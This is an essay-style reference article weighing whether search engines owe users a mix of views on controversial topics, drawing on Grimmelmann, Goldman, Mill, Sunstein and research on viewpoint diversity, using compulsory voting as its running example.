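# Search engines and balanced views: whether ranking by relevance is enough on controversial topics

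## What relevance ranking is, and what makes a topic controversial

A search engine takes a few words from a user, called a query, and returns an ordered list of documents from a very large collection. Software that does this is called a retrieval system. Library catalogues contain one, and so do AI assistants that look things up before they answer. Most retrieval systems order documents by relevance, which means roughly how well each document fits the query. For most searches this is uncontroversial. Someone who asks for the population of Paris wants a number, and the best page gives it correctly. But people also search for answers to questions on which the public disagrees, and the pages that best fit those queries may all take the same side. A user who reads only the first few might not see the opposing case. People disagree about whether the search engine's operator owes that user anything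 beyond relevant pages.

### From typed words to ten results

By the time a user types "should voting be compulsory", the company behind the search engine has already done most of the work. It has been running a crawler, a program that starts from a list of websites, copies their pages and follows the links on them to more pages. The copies go into an index, a database that the engine searches in place of the live web. According to *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025), an antitrust ruling by the US District Court for the District of Columbia, Google extracts about 1 trillion links and cuts them to about 100 billion that it processes for possible indexing. If a pamphlet on compulsory voting never makes it into the index, no query will bring it up, however good the pamphlet is.

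Software then interprets the query. *Automatically generating and ranking results*, Google's undated public account of its own ranking, describes a synonym system that matches a search for "change laptop brightness" with pages where the manufacturer wrote "adjust laptop brightness". The same system should match a query about compulsory voting with a page about "mandatory voting". Results also depend on the user's location. A search for "football" brings up the Chicago Bears in Chicago and the Premier League in London, so a user in Australia, where voting is already compulsory, may get different pages about compulsory voting from a user in Illinois.

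For a common query, a first rough selection can still leave tens of thousands of pages, and the engine then picks several hundred of these to score closely. Google lists some of the scoring factors: whether the query's words appear in a page's headings and text, how earlier users interacted with the results, whether prominent websites link to the page and, when other things are roughly equal, whether the page loads quickly and works on a phone. The list does not include stance, the side a document takes on a question (for, against or neutral). Google also says its systems "are not designed to analyse subjective concepts", such as a page's viewpoint or political leaning.

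The search engine then sorts the pages by score. Suppose a think tank's essay in favour of compulsory voting scores 0.92, a newspaper column on the same side 0.90, an encyclopedia article 0.87 and an essay against 0.71. The user sees them in that order. If seven more pages in favour are added, each with a score of 0.75, ten pages outscore the essay against, and it drops off a first page of ten results even though the essay itself hasn't changed.

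Relevance-only ranking scores each document on how well it fits the query, regardless of what else is on the list, and orders documents by that score. Traditional retrieval models work this way, as Zhai, Cohen and Lafferty explain in *Beyond Independent Relevance* (2003). Commercial engines also consider other factors, such as freshness, so none ranks by relevance alone. Relevance-only ranking is based on the probability ranking principle, which holds that documents should be listed from most to least likely to be relevant. In *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR* (1977), Robertson found this principle valid only under certain assumptions.

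### Fit to the topic, and usefulness

"Relevant" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Topical relevance is how well a document fits the subject of the query, and usefulness is how well it serves the purpose behind the query. Robertson wrote of "relevance or usefulness" in a single phrase, but a document can have one without the other. *General Guidelines* (2025), Google's handbook for the people who judge the quality of search results, gives examples. A page about an overheated pet matches both words of the query "hot dog", but almost nobody wants it. A recipe for egg salad is about egg salad, but it does not help someone who typed "is egg salad healthy" unless it includes some nutritional information.

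The voting query has the same gap between topical relevance and usefulness. A student who must defend compulsory voting in a debate wants the strongest arguments in favour. An undecided voter before a referendum wants the arguments on each side, and a political scientist may only want turnout figures. A campaign group's leaflet in favour is equally on topic for all three. It could be the best page on the web for the student, but it gives the undecided voter only half of what they need. The engine receives the same four words from each of them. A list of ten leaflets in favour would easily pass a test of topical relevance, but its usefulness would depend on who is asking.

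Ranking is partly a response to this uncertainty. Robertson and Belkin (1978), in *Ranking in Principle*, gave two reasons for ranking documents: relevance comes in degrees, and retrieval is approximate. These two reasons lead to different orders. An encyclopedia's overview of compulsory voting will probably help nearly every searcher a little. A long legal analysis of fines for not voting would be exactly right for a few searchers and useless to the rest. Ranking by the probability of relevance favours the overview, while ranking by the degree of relevance can favour the legal analysis. Robertson and Belkin concluded that neither principle is adequate alone. They thought the only general solution would be to examine how every possible ranking affects the user, which no working system can do.

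Engines therefore estimate relevance, and they draw on two main kinds of evidence: human judgments and clicks.

The human judgments come from raters who look at a query and a result together. In *General Guidelines*, Google asks them to work out what the user wanted to do and then rate the result on a scale from "Fails to Meet" to "Fully Meets". A result can earn "Fully Meets" only if nearly all users want the same specific thing, as with the query "amazon", where people want the shop's website. No page could earn that rating for "should voting be compulsory". Although the scale measures usefulness, an informational page must also be accurate to earn the next rating down, "Highly Meets", and a medical or scientific page must match the well-established consensus unless the user is clearly looking for an alternative viewpoint. Raters must not let their own political views affect their ratings.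 Google uses the ratings to measure how well its search engine works and as examples of helpful and unhelpful results. No single rating moves a page up or down, since people could never rate every page on the web.

Clicks are far more numerous than raters' scores. According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia, Google records which link a user opens, how long the user hovers over a link, and whether and how quickly the user returns from the page. One Google system, Navboost, aggregates these records for the web results shown for each query; a witness compared it to a giant table. Google trains another system, a machine-learning model called RankEmbed, on a portion of 70 days of search logs and on the raters' scores, so both kinds of evidence contribute to the same ranking.

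Both are indirect measures of what the designer wants to know. Clicks are especially hard to interpret on questions like the voting one. A user who believes that voting should be voluntary may open a page in favour of compulsion and leave after five seconds, and the log looks the same whether the page was poor or merely unwelcome. Users can also click only on what the engine has shown them, so it helps to distinguish exposure, meaning what a user is shown, from what the user goes on to click or read.

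*General Guidelines* tells Google's raters that searches which "involve many perspectives need a diverse set of results". A ranking system that was not designed to analyse viewpoints could still produce a variety of stances, but only indirectly, for instance by returning a range of websites and formats.

AI assistants now also use relevance ranking. A language model, the program that writes an assistant's answers, learns from text collected up to some date, and it can make up facts. Retrieval-augmented generation addresses both problems by having the model write its answer from documents that a retrieval system has just fetched. As the US District Court for the District of Columbia described the process, the assistant turns the user's question into search queries, sends them to a search engine, takes in the results and writes a reply, often with links. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries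 at the top of its results pages, also draw on search results. FastSearch, the tool Google uses to fetch web pages for its Gemini models, retrieves fewer documents than the full search engine, which makes it faster but lowers the quality of the results. Someone who asks such an assistant the voting question gets one piece of prose, but a ranking still decided which pages went into it.

### What makes a topic controversial

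A controversial topic is a question that many people answer in opposing ways. Draws (2023), in *Understanding Viewpoint Biases in Web Search Results*, uses the term "debated topics" for issues under continuing discussion that at least some participants regard as unresolved. This definition is deliberately wide enough to include the shape of the Earth, which science can answer, and racial segregation, which a large majority rejects. Draws then sets such cases aside to study questions with legitimate arguments on both sides, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The restriction matters because a rule for search results that seems fair for school uniforms may look absurd for the shape of the Earth.

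The dispute over compulsory voting is about values, so more data would not settle it. Two people can agree on how much a fine for non-voters would raise turnout and still disagree about the fine, because one sees voting as a duty, like jury service, and the other sees it as a right that people may choose not to use.

Other disputes are about facts that the evidence hasn't yet settled. Research could in principle show whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, but economists have studied the question for decades and still disagree about how large the effect is and when it appears. A reader who finds only one camp's papers will misjudge what is known, even if every paper is careful work.

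In other disputes, people reject settled evidence. Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, Hawaii. The state holds the record of his birth, and the White House published the long-form certificate in 2011. Many people continued to believe he was born in Kenya, so the topic is controversial in the sense that matters for a search engine, because people search for it and disagree about the answer. Giving each answer half of the results would be false balance, which means presenting two sides as comparable when the evidence strongly favours one.

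Queries do not always fit one of these kinds. "Should voting be compulsory" is mostly about values, but "does compulsory voting help poorer voters" is about evidence, and a user may search for one while trying to answer the other. People also disagree about which kind a question is. Someone who doubts Obama's birth certificate will usually describe the matter as open, and a campaigner may insist that the facts settle a question of values. Any rule that treats the kinds differently therefore needs somebody to decide which kind a query belongs to.

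The labels "for" and "against" leave a lot out. Draws rates stances on a seven-point scale from strongly opposing to strongly supporting, and separates a stance from the type of reason behind it, such as moral, economic or functional. Two pages might both favour compulsory voting, one because citizens owe it to each other and the other because it raises turnout. Viewpoint diversity measures how many of the existing positions appear in a set of results, and how prominently. Balance is stronger because it requires a particular distribution of stances. People who ask for it may mean equal shares, shares that follow public opinion or shares that follow the evidence.

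People often confuse three terms for how a user ends up with a narrow set of views. A filter bubble is a narrowing of what a person is shown because an algorithm adapts to that person's past behaviour, as when a search engine moves libertarian sites up for a user who often opens them. An echo chamber is a narrowing that comes from people's own choices of sources, contacts and search words, and it can form even if the algorithm uses no data about them. The narrow search effect arises when people word a query to match what they already believe and relevance ranking returns results that match the wording, so "benefits of compulsory voting" and "why compulsory voting is wrong" produce different lists for anyone who types them. Google denies that its search engine puts people in filter bubbles, though it does use location, past searches and settings to choose results. Even if Google is right,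 its users can still be subject to echo chambers and the narrow search effect.

### The question and three answers

When a user searches on a controversial topic, is it enough for the engine to return the most relevant pages, or is its operator also responsible to the user for the mix of views in the results? One answer is that relevance is enough, and that users who want a range of views can look for them. Another is that the operator has a duty to show opposing views, even to people who did not ask for them. A third is that the ranking should follow the evidence, even if the results then favor one side.

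## The case for ranking by relevance and leaving breadth to the user

The fullest defence of the view that relevance is enough comes from American law professors who were mostly writing about "search neutrality", a proposed legal duty on search engines to treat the websites they rank even-handedly. Google's competitors, some academics and some public-interest groups called for such a duty around 2010. James Grimmelmann, now a law professor at Cornell, thought it would protect websites at the expense of the people searching. In *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality* (2010), he predicted that it would make results "spammier, more confusing, and less diverse". People who want search engines to show opposing views have a different case, because they are complaining on behalf of users, but much of the reply to search neutrality applies to them too.

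Supporters of ranking by relevance argue that users know their own purposes better than anyone else, that the operator of a search engine has a duty to serve those purposes, that a user who wants both sides of a question can ask for both, and that a dominant company that pursues any goal other than relevance becomes a political editor. By "relevance" they mean usefulness to the person searching, since topical relevance alone would be much harder to defend.

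### Why no ranking is neutral

Grimmelmann collected eight meanings of search neutrality and rejected all of them as a basis for regulation. One was equality, which would forbid a search engine to distinguish between websites at all, even though people use search engines to do exactly that. Another was objectivity, which would require the engine to return only correct results. But users have different aims, so two engines can rank a page differently without either being wrong. When a website called Foundem pointed out that Yahoo ranked it higher than Google did, Grimmelmann asked why anyone should assume Yahoo was right.

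Grimmelmann also rejects a ban on bias. The Technium's *No Search Neutrality, Please*, a blog post that summarises the essay, quotes his argument that an engine with no built-in values would reproduce the slant of the web, which is heavily commercial and full of spam. On compulsory voting, such an engine might favour whichever side had published more pages and worked harder to promote them.

Grimmelmann also argued that anyone who wants Google to steer people towards views unlike their own has "gone back to asserting the objective correctness of search results", a passage Goldman quotes in *Grimmelmann on "Search Neutrality"*. Requiring a mix of views means making a claim about what a good answer contains. Someone who thinks four of the ten results on compulsory voting should oppose it needs a reason other than neutrality for choosing four.

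In *Listeners' Choices Online* (2025), Grimmelmann put the argument in a more general form. Hosting a page means making it available to anyone who requests it, and selection means recommending some pages over others. A company can host everything, so a rule of equal treatment makes sense for hosting. Selection is different because attention is scarce. Moving one page up moves another down, and a regulator who prescribes the order has to prefer some pages to others because of what they contain. Grimmelmann calls a state order to insert material into someone's results "compelled listening". (Whether free-speech law protects rankings from such orders is a separate question from whether the orders are a good idea.)

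Grimmelmann's argument that no order is neutral works well against anyone who presents their preferred mix of results as neutral, but it does less to support relevance. An order based on usefulness isn't neutral either, and someone who wants results to include opposing views can defend that goal without calling it neutral. Grimmelmann therefore needs a positive reason for putting the user's purposes first.

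### The search engine as an adviser

That reason is a theory about what kind of service a search engine provides. Some legal writers had treated search engines as conduits for websites' speech, and others as editors who speak through their choices. In *Speech Engines Goes Gold* (2014), a short summary of the law review article *Speech Engines*, Grimmelmann proposed thinking of them mainly as advisers to their users. A librarian asked for something on compulsory voting has to guess what the reader wants. The reader may think the guess was poor, but has a much more serious complaint if the librarian knew of a better book and deliberately kept it back.

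The theory separates two questions about a ranking. The first is which pages the user will find relevant. Companies can only guess at this, and their guesses will reasonably differ. The second is whether a company showed the pages it judged most likely to be relevant. This is a matter of fact that an investigator could in principle check, and a company that showed other pages was disloyal. On this theory, a regulator may step in to prevent dishonesty, but not merely because it disagrees with a ranking.

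Suppose Google's systems rank an essay against compulsory voting eleventh because they predict that few searchers would find it useful. Under this theory, the user has no grounds for complaint, even if all ten results above it favour compulsion. The user would have grounds if the systems had ranked the essay third and a manager had moved it to eleventh to please an advertiser. The final list is the same in both cases, so counting the stances on the page can't distinguish them.

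Grimmelmann defends relevance as the operator's aim, but wants the law to check only that the operator pursues it honestly. He would allow rules that stop an operator from preferring its own products simply because they are its own, and that make it disclose financial ties to the sites it recommends. He would not have regulators enforce relevance itself. In *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality* (2011), a blog post with the same title as the essay, he called a duty to maximise user satisfaction too vague to enforce.

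Loyalty to users does not by itself justify relevance-only ranking, though. An adviser who knew that half the people typing "should voting be compulsory" were undecided would include something from each side, because many of them came for that. Relevance-only ranking can't account for this, because it scores each page separately. The second-best essay in favour gets the same score whether or not the best one is already on the list, even though it adds much less when the best one is there. So an operator could fail its users by the adviser theory's own standard if it believed they wanted several views and gave them one.

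In about 2006, Google described the perfect search engine as one that would "understand exactly what you mean and give back exactly what you want", which is close to Grimmelmann's idea of a search engine as an adviser. Google's current handbook for raters asks for diverse results where a search involves many perspectives, which fits this theory if people running such searches usually want more than one. The theory only rules out adding an opposing essay for people who, in the operator's honest judgment, don't want it. Supporters of a duty to show opposing views disagree with Grimmelmann on this point, because they would add the essay even for those people.

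### Why Goldman defends search engine bias

Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, reached similar conclusions but put more weight on markets. His chapter in *Web Search*, edited by Spink and Zimmer (2008), begins with a point that Google's critics often make, which is that people decide what to index, which factors the ranking formula includes and how much each factor counts, and sometimes intervene manually. Google's help pages at the time denied that people manipulated its results. In November 2005, however, Goldman found that a Google search for the word "Jew" produced a special notice about offensive results, with a link to an explanation.

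Goldman regards search engines as media companies whose choices systematically favour some kinds of content over others. He calls this bias "necessary and desirable". A search engine that made no such choices would soon fill with spam and fraud, and users would have no reason to visit it.

Google now says its ranking systems are not designed to analyse a page's viewpoint. This is compatible with Goldman's argument, because a system can favour one side without measuring political leaning. Goldman's chapter describes one way this can happen. Google counted links from other sites as votes for a page and gave more weight to links from popular sites. Well-known and well-funded organisations attract more links, so their pages rank higher, more people see them, and they gain more links. If most of the large organisations that write about compulsory voting were on one side, the ranking could favour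 that side without anyone at Google intending it.

This challenges the claim that a dominant company becomes a political editor if it pursues any goal besides relevance. If Goldman is right, the company is already an editor whose choices have political effects. A narrower version of the claim still holds. A company can try to predict what each reader wants without having an opinion about compulsory voting, but to enforce a mix of views it has to decide which positions count, which pages represent them and how many places each gets. Goldman made the same point about governments, arguing that regulation would become "a vehicle for normative views about what searchers should see". This seems right, and it is a drawback of requiring balance. Whether the drawback is acceptable depends on how much harm one-sided results do.

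Goldman expected competition to limit bias because users who don't get what they want can easily try another engine. He cited one survey in which 63% of searchers used two or more engines, and another in which up to 47% tried a second engine when the first disappointed them. He also expected personalised ranking to reduce the advantage of the few sites at the top, since different users would see different sites there.

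Competition looks like a weaker safeguard now. Grimmelmann, who is sympathetic to search engines, acknowledges that Google has a dominant share of general web search in the United States, though he points to Bing, DuckDuckGo and Kagi as good alternatives. But more competitors wouldn't fully solve the problem, because users only leave over failures they notice, such as getting pages about football when they asked about voting. Someone who gets ten well-written essays in favour of compulsory voting may go away satisfied. Goldman conceded that searchers "may never consider what results they are not seeing", though he still thought market forces were powerful. Personalisation wouldn't reveal the opposing essays either, and it could hide them more thoroughly if it adapted to users' opinions.

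He also argued that regulation would make search worse. Working out what someone wants from two or three words is hard, and he doubted that governments would do it better than companies competing for users. If the law forced pages into the results, many users would find them irrelevant and trust the search engine less. This is a reasonable worry about legal mandates, but it doesn't apply in the same way to a company that broadens its results by choice, which can test the change and withdraw it if users are worse off.

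### What users cannot see

Users know their own purposes. Only the student knows, for example, that she has to defend compulsory voting in a debate on Friday. But users can't always tell whether a list of results serves their purpose. An undecided voter who wants the best arguments for and against a proposal can't tell from ten results whether the best argument against it is among them, because the voter would have to know what the search engine left off the page.

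*Responsible Opinion Formation on Debated Topics in Web Search* (Rieger, Draws and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on this kind of search, suggests that the problem is common. It reports that users tend to assume that highly ranked results are relevant and accurate, and that they find it hard to judge whether the information is complete because companies don't fully explain their ranking criteria. People also tend to favour results that confirm what they already believe, often without realising it. Searching without a clear purpose seems to make such biases more likely, and time pressure may too. Yet people may well start out intending to look at several viewpoints, so some end up with less variety than they wanted. Defenders of ranking by relevance should care about this because it is a failure by the user's own standards.

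Clicks are a doubtful guide to what users want. Goldman's chapter mentions a study by Thorsten Joachims, a computer scientist at Cornell, in which the first search result received 42% of the clicks and the second received 8%. When Joachims swapped the two, the result now in first place still received 34%, so users were responding largely to position. An operator that uses clicks to learn what people want is therefore partly measuring the effect of its own earlier rankings.

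The claim that users can ask for both sides holds up better on some topics than on others, because people can't ask for a position they don't know exists. The claim is nearly true for compulsory voting, since everyone knows that some people oppose it and can search for "arguments against compulsory voting". But someone who has read only that a higher minimum wage destroys jobs may not realise that many economists dispute this, and so may have no reason to look for their work. Even on voting, a user who knows the arguments for and against fines may never have heard of the proposal to pay people a small sum for turning out.

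Defenders of relevance reply that every list leaves out almost everything, so a duty to show users what they didn't know to ask for has no obvious limit. That is a good reason to doubt that any list could be complete, but a weak reason to leave out a major position that the operator could easily have included. Defenders also suggest teaching people how search works. When a reader proposed this under his 2011 post, Grimmelmann agreed that media literacy was "an important, ongoing project in education". Education should help people who are willing to check, but they still have to suspect that something is missing.

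The autonomy argument also has a limit, which Grimmelmann recognises. People who value free speech mainly because it lets citizens govern themselves may worry about groups of like-minded users who hear only each other. Grimmelmann calls this a powerful argument and accepts that answering it by appealing only to listeners' choices would "beg the question". Rieger and colleagues similarly distinguish relevance to a user's needs from relevance to democratic values. A user might get exactly what they want while the electorate becomes less well informed. If so, better predictions of what users want would not remove the disagreement.

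### Keeping the ranking and adding controls

The position has a strict and a moderate version. The strict version holds that an operator owes users nothing more than an honest ranking by relevance. In the moderate version, the operator ranks by relevance by default but also provides visible controls for users who want broader results. The objection about missing results is much more damaging to the strict version, because users can at least learn from a control that there is more to see.

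Grimmelmann's recent work supports the moderate version. In *Listeners' Choices Online*, he argues that social media companies could offer a chronological feed alongside their ranked one. The option would give users more choice, but forcing everyone to use it would give them less. Web search has no equally simple alternative, since almost any way of ordering billions of pages involves disputable choices. But a button marked "show other views" would work similarly, letting the user open a second list while leaving the original in place.

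He also favours middleware, software from an outside company that takes over ranking what a platform's users see. The original proposal concerned social media. Applied to search, it would let one person choose a newspaper's ranking and another choose a university library's, so neither would depend on Google's idea of a good mix.

Rieger and colleagues discuss tools that fit more easily into an ordinary results page. A search engine could label the stance of each result, suggest a differently worded query, or explain why a page ranks where it does. It could also attach warning labels, which they consider a promising way to support less biased searching. They say the aim should be to help people engage with diverse viewpoints without guiding them towards any one. Another option is self-nudging, in which people choose settings that influence their later behaviour, such as asking for a wider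 mix of sources. This has worked for news, and Rieger and colleagues recommend studying it in web search.

However, Rieger and colleagues note that users rarely customise their settings and mostly keep the defaults. Most users would like a button for broader results, but they may not use it. If the default stays a list ordered purely by relevance, the moderate version may have much the same effect as the strict one. If the operator makes the broader list the default, most people will see opposing views without having asked for them, and the operator is no longer leaving breadth to the user. A prominent button next to the results on controversial topics seems a reasonable compromise, though it works only if the software can recognise those topics.

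Tools that change behaviour may also manipulate people. Suppose a search engine labels a page with a warning that it may reinforce the reader's existing opinion. The page stays where it was, and the reader can think about the warning and open the page anyway. If the engine also hides the page until the reader clicks to reveal it, some readers will skip it just to avoid the extra click. A fall in clicks on opinion-confirming pages then wouldn't show whether readers had reconsidered or just avoided the effort. An experiment has to compare labels alone with labels on hidden results to separate the two effects. If most of the fall came from the hiding, the tool would be steering people without engaging their judgment, and someone who defends relevance in the name of autonomy should object to that even when it leads to broader reading.

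Such a warning also depends on knowing the reader's opinion, which the operator could ask for or infer from past behaviour. Rieger and colleagues warn that predicting users' opinions to personalise results would raise substantial privacy concerns. A plain stance label, such as "argues against compulsory voting", avoids these concerns because it describes the page and is the same for everyone.

Stance labels bring back some of the worry about political editors. Somebody has to decide that an essay is against compulsory voting, and Google would need software to make that judgment, which it says its ranking systems are not designed to do. A wrong label would probably matter less than a ranking mistake that keeps a page from appearing, because readers can open the labelled page and check. Users could also choose an outside organisation to supply the labels, as they would with middleware. That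 would take the decision away from Google, although many people might choose a labeller that shares their politics.

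## The case for a duty to show opposing views

A stance label or a button for broader results mainly helps people who already suspect that something is missing. Some critics of relevance ranking want to reach everyone else too. If all ten results for "should voting be compulsory" favour compulsion, they think the operator should add the case against, even for a user who never asked for it. Their argument draws on several writers, most of whom were after something slightly different, and it goes roughly like this:

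1. People form many of their moral and political opinions through search.
2. To form an opinion well, a person needs contact with the reasons on the other side.
3. Users cannot easily arrange that contact for themselves.
4. Search engines can arrange it.
5. So the companies that run search engines ought to arrange it.

Being able to help someone doesn't always create a duty to help, so the conclusion needs more support than the four claims above it provide.

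### Search as part of public life

In *Shaping the web* (2000, reprinted 2007), Lucas Introna and Helen Nissenbaum made an early case that search rankings are a political matter. They argued that search engines systematically exclude some sites and give prominence to others, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident. They saw the web as a public good and thought this narrowing would make it less valuable as a public forum. A small group that opposes fines for non-voters can publish a page for almost nothing, but the page adds little to public debate if nobody can find it.

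This complaint is about which sites people see, so ten pages from ten obscure groups might satisfy it even if all ten favoured compulsory voting. Introna and Nissenbaum also proposed a different remedy. According to Elgesem (2008), in *Search engines and the public use of reason*, they wanted companies to publish the details of their ranking algorithms. Elgesem, an information scientist at the University of Bergen, replied that this would help spammers more than users. Their contribution to the argument for a duty is the idea that a search is more than a private transaction between a company and a customer.

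*Does Google shape what we know?*, a reply to Introna and Nissenbaum, argues that search engines only channel attention towards content that other people have made, and that users determine the outcome. This fairly corrects anyone who thinks that operators plan the slant of their results. But the case for a duty to show opposing views requires only that search engines channel attention, because a voter who reads three essays in favour of compulsion and none against has learned the same things whether we say Google shaped or channelled her attention.

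A better reason for caution is that people have other sources. In *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, which is about software that picks news stories for readers, Helberger (2019) points out that people may already get what they need from conversations with friends or from parts of a website that no algorithm has personalised. During a referendum on compulsory voting, most voters would probably hear from both campaigns whatever Google showed them. Someone who looks up the question in a year without a referendum may have no other source, so a one-sided list of results would matter more.

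### Why Mill wanted people to hear their opponents

The classic source for the claim that people need to hear opposing reasons is the second chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill was arguing against censorship and the social pressure that keeps unpopular opinions quiet, but much of the chapter is about what happens to people who hear only one side.

An opinion that people don't hear may be true. More often, Mill thought, each side is partly right. For example, supporters of compulsory voting could be right that low turnout leaves poor people under-represented, while opponents could be right that fines fall hardest on those same people. A reader who has seen only the supporters' arguments might misjudge the policy without believing anything false.

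Mill also thought that people lose something by not hearing opposing views even when their own opinion is entirely correct. "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that," he wrote. On moral and political questions, he estimated that three-quarters of the case for any disputed opinion consists of answering whatever seems to favour a different one. He argued that someone who doesn't know the other side's reasons has no ground for preferring either opinion and ought to suspend judgment. He exempted mathematics, where all the argument is on one side, but not natural science, where someone must still show why the rival explanation fails.

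Mill argued that people must hear opposing arguments in their most persuasive form, from those "who actually believe them". Hearing them from their own teachers, along with refutations, was not enough. This is a demanding standard for a search engine. A campaign group's page of "common objections answered" would fail it, and so, probably, would an encyclopedia article that summarises both sides neutrally. Search results on compulsory voting, for example, would need to include an essay by someone who really opposes it and argues against it as hard as possible, which search engines are at least well placed to find.

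Mill considered the reply that ordinary people can leave opposing arguments to experts. He answered that experts can't deal with objections that nobody is free to state. He also compared the idea to the Catholic Church's practice of letting trusted clergy read heretical books but usually keeping those books from the laity. Protestants, he said, held that each person is responsible for choosing a religion and can't pass that responsibility to teachers. Voters seem to be in a similar position, since nobody else can take responsibility for their votes.

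Mill's case against silencing people doesn't by itself give them a right to a place in the top ten results, because a low rank isn't censorship. The opponent's essay is still on the web, and anyone can link to it or search for it by name. Some of Mill's other remarks apply more closely to ranking. He feared "the quiet suppression of half of" the truth more than open conflict between its parts. He noticed that a person who learns only from teachers or books "is under no compulsion to hear both sides", and he wanted teachers to find some contrivance for making a question's difficulties vivid to learners when no opponent was there to press them. A results page that included the best essay against compulsory voting would be such a contrivance.

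Mill accepted that free discussion often makes committed partisans more rigid, a possibility researchers have since tested. He thought the benefit went to calmer bystanders. For a search engine, that would mean undecided voters more than campaigners.

### Why users might not manage this alone

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued since the early days of the web that people need encounters they didn't choose. His chapter *The Daily Me* (2017) starts from a 1995 prediction by the technologist Nicholas Negroponte that everyone would soon have a personal news package with each part selected in advance. Sunstein thinks people would lose something as a result. In Harvard Magazine's *The Internet* (2009), he describes city parks and pavements as an "architecture of serendipity" that brings people into contact with ideas they weren't looking for, and says that general-interest newspapers and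 broadcasters used to do the same. Someone reading a printed paper may notice a headline, read a paragraph and then finish the article, which might conceivably change their life.

The comparison between newspapers and search is imperfect. A newspaper reader hasn't asked a question, so an editor who puts a story about compulsory voting next to the football coverage doesn't interrupt anything, whereas a searcher has asked for something in particular. But if she asked about compulsory voting, an essay against it answers her question, so it is a much smaller intrusion than most of what Sunstein has in mind.

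Eli Pariser's book *The Filter Bubble* (2011) added a worry that the range of views people see could narrow without their choosing or noticing it. Helberger explains that this differs from older fears about a fragmented press because the user has little control over the process and can't see how it works. Someone who buys a socialist newspaper knows its politics, but someone whose search results have shifted towards her past clicks gets no such signal. According to the abstract of Bozdag's thesis *Bursting the Filter Bubble*, online services say that personalisation gives each user the most relevant information, while critics say that it gives people agreeable political views and never challenges them. Helberger, Karppinen and D'Acunto (2018) note in *Exposure diversity as a design principle* that some researchers find the fears poorly supported. Pariser's moral point doesn't depend on how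 common the narrowing is, because people can't correct a slant they have no way of noticing.

The narrow search effect can slant results even without personalisation. Oleg Urminsky, who studies the effect at the University of Chicago, explained in Chicago Booth Review's *Should AI Disagree with You?* (2026) that pages on a topic often fall into separate groups that hardly overlap. A search for the health benefits of caffeine leads to one group and a search for its risks leads to another, sometimes on the same website.

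Users could avoid one-sided results quite easily if they knew that the wording of a query matters. Urminsky found that a neutral query about the "health effects" of caffeine, or one that mentions both benefits and risks, brings back a mix of results. Telling users about this, as Grimmelmann suggested when he supported media literacy, "didn't seem to work very well" when Urminsky's team tried it, though he added that they could test it only in a limited way. Changing what the platform did had a stronger effect. If that result holds up, it supports the claim that operators are better placed than users to supply the missing side.

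### The user's interest and other people's

Suppose the search results on compulsory voting leave out every argument against it, and a user votes accordingly. Someone could object for her sake, because she now holds an opinion she couldn't defend, or for the sake of everyone else who has to live under the law. Mill's argument about knowing one's own case is mainly about the user, while Sunstein's is about everyone else. According to *Pointing at the Wrong Villain* in the Los Angeles Review of Books, Sunstein regards the United States as an experiment in deliberative democracy, in which differences among citizens are a creative force. He fears that people who talk only to those who agree with them will move to more extreme versions of what they already think.

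The two complaints justify different policies, most clearly when a user doesn't want to see opposing views. If the duty exists for her own sake, she can waive it. A student who has to defend compulsory voting in a debate may want ten pages in favour, and an operator that cares about her interests should let her have them. A duty to the user therefore supports showing an opposing essay by default, with a simple way to turn it off. But if the duty exists for the sake of other voters, her refusal doesn't settle the matter, just as a driver can't waive other people's interest in whether her brakes work. That could support showing an opposing essay with no way to turn it off.

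Fellow citizens' interest in what a searcher believes allows more interference than her own interest does, but it covers fewer topics. Her own interest in well-founded beliefs extends to anything she might get wrong, including caffeine and mortgages. Her fellow citizens have a stake in what she thinks about compulsory voting, but very little in how much coffee she drinks.

Other citizens have only a limited claim on what a searcher reads, even in politics. Democracies let people vote without having read anything, and countries with compulsory voting make people turn up without making them study the arguments first. It would be odd if other citizens had a right to make a searcher read an essay before a referendum. At most, they can claim that she should be shown opposing views. They also have little reason to care about any single search, because they are affected by what millions of voters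 see. An operator could therefore probably satisfy them by showing broad results to most people and narrow results to the few who insist on them.

Acting for someone's own good without being asked is paternalism, and many people dislike it in a search engine. Helberger mentions a long-standing liberal complaint that the media patronise their audiences. She also quotes the media scholar Jesper Strömbäck, for whom expecting people in general to spend their lives keeping up with the news "is to demand too much". A person who looks up compulsory voting on her phone might reasonably say that she only wanted an answer to her question.

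One reply to the charge of paternalism is that the searcher may have wanted broader results all along. Urminsky pointed out that if people search to win an argument with a friend, a one-sided list serves them well and shouldn't be called a problem. His team therefore asked participants about their goals, and those looking into caffeine wanted to understand its effects better, not to have their views reinforced. Showing such people both sides serves their aims, so it isn't paternalistic. But the researchers chose topics on which they expected that answer, and Urminsky said that the answers on "hot-button political issues" would be quite different. The reply is therefore weakest on questions like compulsory voting, where supporters of the duty most want it to apply.

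Another reply starts from Grimmelmann's own point that no ranking is neutral. An operator has to choose how broad the default results are, and choosing narrow ones is also a decision about what users will see. Adding an opposing essay also takes little away. If nine pages already favour compulsion, a tenth would add little, and a user who isn't interested in the essay that replaces it can scroll past. She loses one result in ten, which is much less intrusive than most things people call paternalistic. Urminsky would also make it easy to switch between narrow and broad results, which removes most of what remains of the objection.

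Someone who defends the duty for the sake of other citizens can avoid the charge of paternalism, because the aim is no longer the user's own good. But she would have to show that one-sided results lead to worse votes and that an unrequested essay would improve them. She would also have to deal with the risk of manipulation. Helberger says that nudging people towards content raises "tricky ethical questions" about where education stops and manipulation starts, and asks for openness about why a page appears. Readers are free to discount an essay labelled as an opposing view, but they can't do the same with a silent rearrangement of results because they will take it for an ordinary ranking.

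### Whether a private company owes this to anyone

Elgesem argues that search engines have moral obligations because users trust them to give access to what is on the web. Millions of people rely on them every day, and journalists can hardly work without them. One objection is that a search engine is a private service with no civic duties, since it usually costs nothing and dissatisfied users can go elsewhere. Elgesem rejects this because he thinks users' trust creates obligations whatever the service costs.

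But the obligations Elgesem derives are modest. He treats a list of results as a kind of testimony that these are the most relevant pages the engine could find. Like a judge with a witness, the user has to weigh that testimony against what she knows about the subject, her query and the engine. She can't do this if the engine has a hidden bias, because she can't tell whether her wording, the engine's coverage or the bias explains why something is missing. Elgesem concludes that companies must publish their policies, follow them, and avoid undermining users' efforts to reason about results. His example is GoTo, a search engine of the late 1990s that sold its top places to the highest bidder. It attracted few users, but he saw nothing morally wrong with it as long as users knew how it worked.

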